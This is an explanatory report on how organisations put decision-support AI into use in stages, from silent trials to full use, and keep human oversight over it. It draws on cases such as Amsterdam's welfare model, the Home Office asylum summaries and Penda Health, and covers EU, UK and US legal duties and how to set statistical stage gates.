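# Human oversight and monitoring of decision-support AI during staged deployment

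## What decision-support AI is and how it is introduced in stages

Decision-support AI is software that gives a recommendation, a score, a flag or a summary to a person who then makes the decision. Hospitals use it to pick out patients who may be getting worse, and public bodies use it to sort applications or condense long files. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and whoever built it is the provider. A system that did well in its provider's tests can do badly in a particular ward or office, so deployers often introduce it in stages, beginning with a period in which it runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output.

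In health care, a typical system uses a patient's electronic record to estimate how likely the patient is to deteriorate, and raises an alert when that estimate exceeds a set threshold. A doctor or nurse reads the alert and decides whether to act.

Amsterdam's Smart Check is an unusually well-documented example of decision-support AI in welfare. The city built it to help staff decide which benefit applications needed investigating, tried it in 2023 and then dropped it. The tool labelled each application using 15 data points on matters such as housing, income and past benefits. *Researchworthiness* (a machine-translated title) is the city's entry for the tool in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms. According to the entry, one employee then checked whether the labelled application really needed investigating, a second investigated, and a third, in another department,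 decided on the benefit.

Some decision-support systems summarize evidence without recommending a decision. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short document for the official who decides the claim. A summary can still influence the decision by leaving something out, and the official cannot notice the omission without going back to the transcript. When the tool went into regular use in April 2026, the responsible minister told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

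### Where support ends and automated decision begins

A decision is automated if it takes effect without real human judgement on the case. For example, a system might work out whether someone is entitled to a benefit, and how much, without anyone weighing the result. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, updated its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, in March 2026. Under this guidance, whether a decision counts as automated depends on whether it had "meaningful human involvement". Every decision needs a person who reviews it before it takes effect, has the authority to change it, understands the system's logic and limits, and takes account of the data behind the output. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement.

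Some deployers wrongly believe that they meet this test. The ICO looked at how more than 30 employers use recruitment tools that score job candidates, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, a law firm's summary. Most of the employers believed they had decision support because a hiring manager made each selection by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a case study in which the tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The rejections are therefore automated decisions, even though the same manager makes a human decision to select the successful candidate.

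From 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats this as a support tool at risk of becoming the decision-maker in practice. The example is evidence that the tool influenced officers, but it does not establish that they followed it when they should not have, because officers will also agree often with a tool that is often right. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about clinicians, whose high agreement with a tool may reflect sensible reliance or too much of it.

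### A running example

In an invented example, a benefits office is piloting a tool on 1,000 applications a week and plans to use it on 10,000. For each application, the tool recommends "pay" or "investigate", and a person called the reviewer sees the recommendation and decides whether to follow it. The tool is wrong in 10% of cases, meaning that an expert with the whole file would have chosen the other option. That makes 100 wrong recommendations a week in the pilot and 1,000 at full use. If reviewers follow them, some entitled people will be investigated, and some claims that needed a closer look will be paid.

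The office cannot observe the tool's 10% error rate directly, so it estimates the rate from an audit sample. Each week, an expert re-examines 100 randomly chosen cases without seeing the tool's output, and should find about ten errors. One group makes up 10% of applicants, so the sample includes about ten of its members. If the tool is as accurate for them as for everyone else, it will have made an error in about one of those ten cases. In roughly one week out of three, the sample will contain no errors from that group.

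Suppose a decision-support tool makes 1,000 recommendations during one week of a pilot, and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers agree with the tool in 98% of cases, they have overridden it only 20 times. Even if every override was correct, they accepted at least 80 wrong recommendations. Perfect reviewers would have agreed in 90% of cases. An agreement rate therefore means little without an independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong. One reason reviewers accept wrong recommendations is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available information shows it is wrong.

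### The usual stages

Phased testing is an old idea in medicine, and Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, adapted it to AI from the phases of drug trials. Names and details vary, but a deployer's part of the work usually runs like this:

1. In a silent trial (also called shadow mode), the system runs on live cases. The deployer logs the outputs and does not show them to reviewers.
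2. In a small pilot, some reviewers see the outputs on a modest number of real cases, under close watch.
3. In limited use, the system becomes part of ordinary work in some offices, wards or types of case, while others carry on without it.
4. In full use, it covers every case it was meant for.

A stage gate is the set of written conditions that the system must meet before it moves to the next stage. Poursoltan and colleagues note that these ways of running a system need not follow one another, and that more automation is not always the goal. Silent trials are now fairly common in medicine. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running them in pathology, cites a review that found 75 across 16 countries. There is still no formal guidance on how to conduct one, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI after launch.

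A silent trial tests the model on the deployer's own data as they arrive, in addition to the provider's tests on old records. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto of a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. The study measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model had scored 0.90 on images held back from the original data, but it scored 0.50 on 523 kidneys from new clinic visits and classed them all as obstructed.

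The researchers suspected that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for both hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them raised the score to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial on fresh patients. The treating doctors never saw a prediction, so the failure harmed no patients.

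The silent stage also shows how many alerts staff would face and whether the data arrive early enough for an alert to be useful. It gives the deployer a clearer measure of accuracy than they will get later. Once people act on alerts, a good alert can prevent the event it predicted. Poursoltan and colleagues explain that this may make a system that is working look less accurate.

Unlike a silent trial, a small pilot shows how people respond to the system's output. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in reproductive health, lists what to look for: whether alerts reach the right person, whether clinicians understand them, what happens when the system fails, and why people override it. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an eye-screening system that matched specialists on past images but failed in clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting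 and slow internet made it reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work. A silent trial in the same clinics might have caught the rejected images, but probably not the disruption.

Pilots can make a system look better than it is. In the Home Office pilot, officials with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, and a sample check found decisions of similar quality. But specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The finding on quality therefore applies only to the tool combined with these checks, which are expensive to maintain at scale.

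Amsterdam's welfare fraud model shows the risk of changing a system between stages. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, describes how the city first ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had experts re-investigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than citizens. The city reweighted the training data, which removed most of that gap, and began a live pilot in mid-2023. In the pilot, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations mostly increased, although the city had aimed to reduce them.

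Wrong flags depend on the model and the applicants, not on what staff do with the flags, so a second run on that year's applications, without acting on the flags, could probably have exposed the new bias before anyone was investigated because of it. The Toronto team did repeat its silent trial after changing the model. Amsterdam also replaced the old selection process completely with the model during the pilot, which left nothing to compare the model with.

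Limited use allows that comparison on a larger scale. When some offices use the system and similar ones do not yet, a deployer can check whether decisions or outcomes have improved. In a stepped-wedge study, sites switch over at different dates, and the later ones serve as the comparison for the earlier ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prevention in Cardiac Surgery* recommends this design or a randomised trial for this stage. Larger numbers also make differences between groups visible. The Home Office had too few cases in its pilot to test outcomes for every characteristic, and it chose the participating units because they were available, so they may not have been typical.

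In full use, a system handles the complete range of cases and the full workload over time, and the deployer learns how much checking continues. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign group's investigation from October 2026, reports that Home Office specialists checked 0.3% of asylum summaries between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a personal blog, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, or 22%. The pilot's rate was 9%, but the two checks may not have used the same pass mark, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The share of cases checked also falls in the invented benefits office, where an audit sample of 100 covers one case in ten during the pilot and one in a hundred at full use.

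The system can also become less accurate over time because of drift, a change in the cases or in how they relate to outcomes. Drift is unlikely to show up in an eight-week pilot.

### Who reviews what

People can review a system's work in three ways. They can check each case before the decision takes effect, which is often called keeping a human in the loop. They can check cases afterwards, as the auditor in the benefits office does. Or they can supervise the system as a whole by watching totals, such as the share of applications it flags, and change or stop it when those go wrong. Only the first kind of review keeps the system a decision-support tool. A deployer that relies on later checks instead has automated the decision, however good those checks are.

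Reviewers do the first kind of work. The system owner does the second and third. This is the named person in the deployer's organisation who answers for the system and may restrict or suspend it. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* includes naming an accountable owner in the first step, before any pilot. Giving the owner the power to suspend the system matters as much as naming one. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

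The provider knows how the system works and what it is for, but often doesn't know how people use it. The ICO found that many providers of the recruitment tools had not designed or marketed them for making decisions, but that employers used them that way anyway.

Affected people are those the deployer makes decisions about with the system's help, and the communities and groups that speak for them. Their input can be useful well before launch. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients about Smart Check, and according to Lighthouse Reports, the council sharply criticised the project.

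Case review, monitoring and complaints pick up different errors. If the benefits tool mistakes a repaid loan for undeclared income, a reviewer who opens the bank statement can see the mistake at once, but in the weekly totals it is one case among a thousand. If the tool wrongly recommends "investigate" twice as often for the smaller group, each of those recommendations may look reasonable by itself, and a reviewer who handles a few dozen files cannot see the pattern. To find it, someone has to count the wrong recommendations in each group across many cases.

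If the office's record is wrong, for example because it still lists a partner who moved out last year, the tool, the reviewer and the auditor all rely on the same error, so their results agree. Only the applicant knows about the error, and the office may not find out without a complaint.

Complaints also miss many errors. People whom the office pays by mistake rarely report it, and people who do not know that a system was involved cannot report that it failed. For example, according to the Open Rights Group, nobody tells asylum claimants in the UK that AI has summarised their interview. Illingworth adds that a claimant may correct the interview record but may not see the summary.

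## Legal duties on oversight, monitoring and complaints

The strictest rules in EU and UK data-protection law apply to decisions that nobody has meaningfully reviewed, so a deployer avoids them if a person meaningfully reviews each decision. The EU's AI Act and the US government's rules for its own agencies cover decision-support AI even when a person reviews every case. The data-protection rules and the US rules already apply, while the AI Act's main duties for deployers start in December 2027 at the earliest.

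### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing eligibility for public benefits, screening job candidates and helping to examine asylum claims. AI in a regulated product can also be high-risk if product-safety law requires an outside body to assess the product, as it does for many medical devices. The invented benefits tool would fall under Annex III, while a hospital's deterioration alert would usually be covered as a medical device.

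A provider can argue that a tool with an Annex III use is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. An EU authority's version of the Home Office summary tool might qualify for this exception, but the benefits tool could not, because the exception never covers a system that profiles people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps the rule that a provider relying on the exception must document its reasoning before selling the system. A deployer can ask to see that document.

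### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current text.

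Article 26, available in full on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The article requires "necessary support" for overseers but sets no minimum time per case, so a deployer and a regulator could disagree about whether two minutes is enough.

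If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for the Act) without undue delay. The deployer does not have to wait for proof, but someone there must judge whether the risk goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. The Act takes this threshold from product-safety law.

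A "serious incident" triggers faster reporting. The term covers deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the benefits office found that its tool wrongly recommended investigating people from one ethnic group twice as often as others, it might have a serious incident even though nobody was injured. The deployer must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

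Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident to the authority within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. That period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that waits for its next quarterly meeting may leave the provider no time to report. A deployer that cannot reach the provider must report the incident itself. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because the device rules have their own system for reporting physical harm.

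Article 72, on monitoring after sale, also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Much of that data has to come from deployers. The Omnibus dropped a planned binding template for the provider's monitoring plan. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Until then, a deployer and its provider have to agree on what data each will share.

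### What affected people can expect under the AI Act

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system. The duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected, describe how human oversight will work, and say what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This is the closest these articles come to requiring a deployer to run a complaint channel. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, it can cross-refer to its data-protection assessment instead of repeating material.

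Article 26 also requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people that a system is helping to make decisions about them. Article 86 lets anyone seriously affected by such a decision ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it sets no deadline for the answer.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has breached the Act, including a campaign group, can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a new decision on their case.

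These protections are weaker for many patients than for benefit applicants. The rights assessment, the notice and the explanation all depend on the system being listed in Annex III, which covers emergency triage and eligibility for public health care but not medical devices in general. A ward patient monitored by a deterioration alert would probably have none of the three under the AI Act, although medical and data-protection law may give similar rights.

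The Omnibus has made it easier for deployers to monitor AI systems for bias. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a deployer needs to know who belongs to which group, and data-protection law restricts the use of that information. A new Article 4a lets deployers use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The article does not require this monitoring, but deployers who use the data must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards.

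### When the AI Act's duties start

The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed Articles 6 to 27, with one minor exception, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed articles include the duties on human oversight, the duties of deployers and the rights assessment. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

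The postponement does not cover Articles 72, 73, 85 and 86, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. This probably makes little difference for most high-risk systems now in use, because under Article 111 the Act applies to operators of a system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly after them. Public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. These provisions suggest that a person refused a benefit in 2027 could not yet rely on the right to an explanation, but the Omnibus has no express provision on this.

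The exemption also covers later copies of an old system. According to the Omnibus's preamble, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. A private hospital could therefore buy a product in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and the high-risk rules would not apply as long as the design stayed the same. Retraining the model could end the exemption if the provider had not planned for it. A deployer that expects to adjust a system between stages should therefore ask the provider in advance how it would classify the change.

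The Act has no general exemption for pilots. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, a provider may test it in real conditions, alone or with a deployer, under a written testing plan. A deployer that pilots a system already on sale counts as using it.

Article 4 already requires every deployer, whatever the risk level of its system, to take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge they need to use AI sensibly. The Omnibus removed the earlier requirement to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

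### Automated decisions under EU data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act's delays do not affect it. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A deployer may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has given explicit consent. People can generally contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene. *Explaining automated decision-making*, a trade-press article (Rijo, 2026), links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

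Decision support can fall under this article too. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on that score. A benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a score could face the same argument, even though a person signs each decision.

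The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A system that scores benefit applicants or patients will usually need one, even if a human reviews its scores.

### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* says the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive. UK deployers can now automate significant decisions more freely if they have safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator describing the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

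Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The same words appear in the separate rules for the police, in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). The law does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and it lets ministers make regulations on what counts. The more detailed test described earlier, which requires the reviewer to have real authority and understand the system, comes from the regulator's draft guidance.

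The rules on automated decisions apply only when human involvement is not meaningful. The deployer must then tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the outcome. A deployer that wrongly believes its human review is meaningful, like the employers with recruitment tools described earlier, will probably not have prepared to do any of this.

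Automated decisions that use health data need either explicit consent or a specific legal basis. Hospitals therefore also risk having no lawful basis for a decision if clinicians review a system's output only superficially.

Deployers still have no final guidance on the new law. The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a draft on 31 March, and is keeping the previous version, which covers a repealed article, available until it finalises the new one. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the regulator had said the final text would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

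The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account where relevant, so it will carry more weight than the guidance. The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office as the regulator on 30 September, as announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It still goes by the initials ICO.

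UK law on complaints applies to decision support as well as automated decisions. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had to give people a way to complain about the use of their personal data, acknowledge each complaint within 30 days and report the outcome without undue delay. People can also complain to the regulator, but this may not be quick. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened legal action.

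### US federal agencies

Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets the rules for US federal agencies. This memorandum, known as M-25-21, is from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. It binds agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, but not private hospitals or state benefits offices. It also excludes national security systems.

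The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum presumes that AI used for patient risk assessment, decisions on federal benefits or the detection of benefit fraud is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for the decision. Human review does not remove a system from this category. An agency can still argue that the output is only a minor input, but it must do so in writing for uses on the presumed list.

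For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment. An agency without access to the model or its code must test it another way, for example by sending it queries and checking the outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
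3. Monitor the system for harm and for changes in the software, the data or the setting.
4. Train the people who use its output, and assess them.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An existing appeals process can serve.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the system.

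Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put these practices in place and document them. They must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, but only if following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days of granting it.

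Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them. The agency must still apply those practices where practicable and let people opt in and out where possible. The memorandum does not specify how large or long a "limited" pilot may be. Amsterdam's experience suggests that this gap matters, since everyone its welfare model wrongly flagged in 2023 was part of a pilot.

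Anyone checking an agency's compliance can start with the documents it must publish. Each agency had to post a compliance plan by the end of September 2025, and most must post an inventory of their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires a separate inventory entry for each high-impact use. Agencies must also publish a summary of every waiver and of every decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, or state that they have none. The memorandum does not require them to publish test results or impact assessments, so the published documents mainly contain the agency's own claims. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a person denied an appeal cannot rely on it alone to enforce one in court.

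### What the laws leave open

The AI Act, UK data-protection law and M-25-21 set no numerical alarm threshold, so they don't settle whether the invented benefits tool's 10% error rate is too high. The AI Act requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, and the deployer monitors against those instructions. M-25-21 requires a plan for discontinuing AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level" but lets the agency decide what that level is. The European Commission may eventually be more specific in its guidance on monitoring plans and in the guidelines on deployers' duties under Article 26 that the Omnibus requires it to write.

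The laws also do not specify how many cases a deployer should audit or how large a difference between groups should trigger an investigation. They require competent reviewers, but none requires a deployer to measure how often those reviewers catch a wrong recommendation. A deployer can therefore meet the formal requirements without knowing whether its oversight works.

The dates for Articles 72, 73 and 86 in the table are subject to the exemption for older systems.

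| Duty | Source | Who owes it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; softened 27 July 2026 |
| Design the system for human oversight | AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| Assign competent overseers, monitor, keep logs, suspend if there is a risk | AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
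| Tell people that the system helps make decisions about them | AI Act, Article 26(11) | Deployer of an Annex III system | 2 December 2027 |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights | AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some credit and insurance deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitor performance after sale | AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Report serious incidents | AI Act, Article 73 | Provider; deployer if it cannot reach the provider | 2 August 2026 |
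| Take complaints into account | AI Act, Article 85 | Market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026 |
| Explain a decision on request | AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer of an Annex III system | 2 August 2026 |
| Bring older high-risk systems into line | AI Act, Article 111(2) | Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Limit solely automated decisions and provide safeguards | EU GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation making the decision | 25 May 2018 |
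| Assess high-risk data processing | EU GDPR, Article 35 | Organisation responsible for the data, usually the deployer | 25 May 2018 |
| Provide four safeguards for automated decisions | UK GDPR, Article 22C | Organisation making the decision | 5 February 2026 |
| Handle data-protection complaints | UK Data Protection Act 2018, section 164A | Organisation responsible for the data | 19 June 2026 |
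| Follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI | M-25-21, section 4 | US federal agencies | By 3 April 2026 |
| Publish waivers and decisions that a use is not high-impact | M-25-21, section 4 | US federal agencies | By 3 April 2026 |

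## Planning the stages and the conditions for moving on

The laws leave each deployer to decide how well a system must perform before it handles more cases. The deployer should write that decision down as a stage gate before the stage begins, because a team that has spent a year on a system and has already seen the results can usually find a reason to accept them.

### Writing the gate

A stage gate has five parts: the measure, the minimum sample, the pass value, the result that ends the project, and the person who signs. Before its pilot, the invented benefits office might have set this gate for leaving the silent trial:

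| Part of the gate | What the office writes down |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of recommendations that an expert disagrees with, after reading the whole file without seeing the tool's output |
| Minimum sample | 400 randomly chosen cases, spread over four weeks |
| Pass value | At most 48 errors (12%) |
| Result that ends the project | More than 80 errors (20%) |
| Anything in between | The provider may correct the tool once, and the office repeats the trial on new cases |
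| Signature | The system owner, on the expert's written results |

The office has to choose the sample size and the pass value together. Suppose it can accept an error rate of 10% but not 15%. If the expert checks 400 cases and the limit is 12%, a tool with a true error rate of 10% passes about nine times in ten, and a tool at 15% passes about one time in twenty. With only 100 cases and the same limit, the worse tool would pass about one time in four.

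Allowing repeated attempts also weakens a gate. A tool with a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck on each attempt has about a one-in-seven chance of passing at least once in three. The office therefore allows only one repair and specifies a result that would end the project.

About 40 of the 400 cases would come from the group that makes up 10% of applicants. The office would expect four errors among them if the tool were as accurate for this group as for everyone else, and eight if it were wrong twice as often. Chance could easily hide a difference of four errors. If the expert drew another 160 cases from the group, the expected numbers of errors among the 200 would be 20 and 40, and the gate could include a separate pass value for the group.

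The office wants to know whether the right people get paid, and an expert's disagreement is a proxy for that. *AI as an intervention*, an article on testing medical AI, suggests that a silent trial measure this kind of proxy, which it calls a "proximal outcome": one that staff can observe early and that tracks the outcome they care about.

Conditions for moving to the next stage can cover more than error rates. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, US research ethics boards expect researchers running a silent trial to compare results across groups of patients. Before applying for the next stage, the researchers must also document how the system handles difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants. A deployer could add practical conditions, for example that the data arrive in time or that the system stays below a set number of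 alerts per shift.

The expert who audits the cases should not report to the project's manager, and the provider should not choose the sample.

### How deployers have run silent trials

Without formal guidance, deployers have run silent trials in very different ways. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers hospital tools that predict which patients will deteriorate. It found that 71% of the groups that introduced these tools reported a silent or other forward-looking evaluation. The silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months. Only two groups reported the tool's performance on the same measures before and after launch, so the others could not show whether performance had dropped after launch.

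In that review, every group that reported fewer deaths had first run a small trial, typically for about ten months. This does not show that trials make a system safer, because a group that runs a trial is better placed to detect a fall in deaths and perhaps more likely to publish one.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that researchers had paid less attention to silent trials than to building models or running formal clinical studies. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, the studies in the review used inconsistent terms and methods. Most reported technical scores such as AUROC, but many left out how staff would use the system and what the people affected thought of it. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes CANAIRI, an international project that is writing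 guidance for silent trials. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like such trials to become mandatory.

There is even less evidence on what happens after the silent stage. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* searched four databases and found 18 studies that met its criteria, few of which covered systems in live use. Those few came mostly from wealthy countries and radiology, so a benefits office has almost no published experience to draw on.

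A silent trial can also help a deployer choose a system's settings. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, describe how seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester did this. The system can detect 124 findings on a chest X-ray, and each site must decide which findings should move an X-ray up the queue. The team ran the system silently for two months on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors. Two months is too short to learn which of those patients had cancer, so the team also ran it on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

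Prioritising 18 findings would have caught 91% of the known cancers and moved up 11% of the doctors' X-rays. Prioritising 41 would have caught 97% but moved up 38%, which defeats much of the purpose of a queue. Clinicians settled on 32 findings, which caught 96% and moved up 22%.

These figures probably overstate performance somewhat, because the team calculated them on the same X-rays it had used to choose the findings and left out cancers that the original radiologist had not noticed. A deployer that tunes a system during a silent trial needs new cases to test whether the tuned system passes the gate.

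### Choosing a comparison for live use

To find out whether a system improves decisions, the deployer has to compare decisions made with it and without it.

The easiest comparison is between the months before and after launch, but other changes can produce the same result. Penda Health, a network of private clinics in Nairobi, introduced simpler automatic reminders in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. However, Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, and the 40% was a national figure, not its own. The reminders may well have helped, but these numbers cannot show by how much.

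Random assignment of staff solves this problem, because both groups work through the same months, rules and seasons. The main difficulty is that colleagues in the two groups talk to each other. In a later study at Penda, one clinician said that better notes by users of an AI tool had "a ripple effect on non users". Such spillover makes the two groups more alike, so the tool looks less useful than it is.

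A deployer can limit this by assigning whole sites at random. It then needs many sites, because one unusually good or bad site can skew the result when each group has only a few.

In a stepped rollout, or stepped-wedge study, a random draw can decide when each site gets the system. For example, twelve benefits offices could join three at a time, every two months. Managers may accept this more readily than a trial that leaves half the offices out, and the deployer can set a gate before each step. The draw also stops the keenest offices from choosing to go first. But because more offices use the tool over time, a new benefit rule introduced halfway through could look like an effect of the tool unless the analysis allows for it. Once the last group joins, there are no offices without the tool left for comparison.

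### The first AI Consult audit

Penda later built AI Consult, one of the best-documented cases of a decision-support system moving through these stages. Penda's 16 clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, mostly through clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. The first version, launched in February 2024, added a button to the patient record that clinicians could press to send the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and get advice on the case.

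Early on, Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases. It scored the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes, and could not score one case because the notes were too sparse. It found no unsafe advice.

No unsafe outputs among 99 does not mean that the true rate is zero. If a share *p* of all outputs is unsafe, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

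(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Outputs checked, none unsafe | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 99 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024. At a rate of 3%, about 1,100 of those would have involved unsafe advice.

The deployer should also decide in advance what happens if the reviewers find an unsafe output. With one unsafe output, the reviewers need to check about 475 cases, instead of 300, to show that the rate is below 1%. A deployer that keeps adding cases until the figure looks acceptable can no longer claim 95% confidence.

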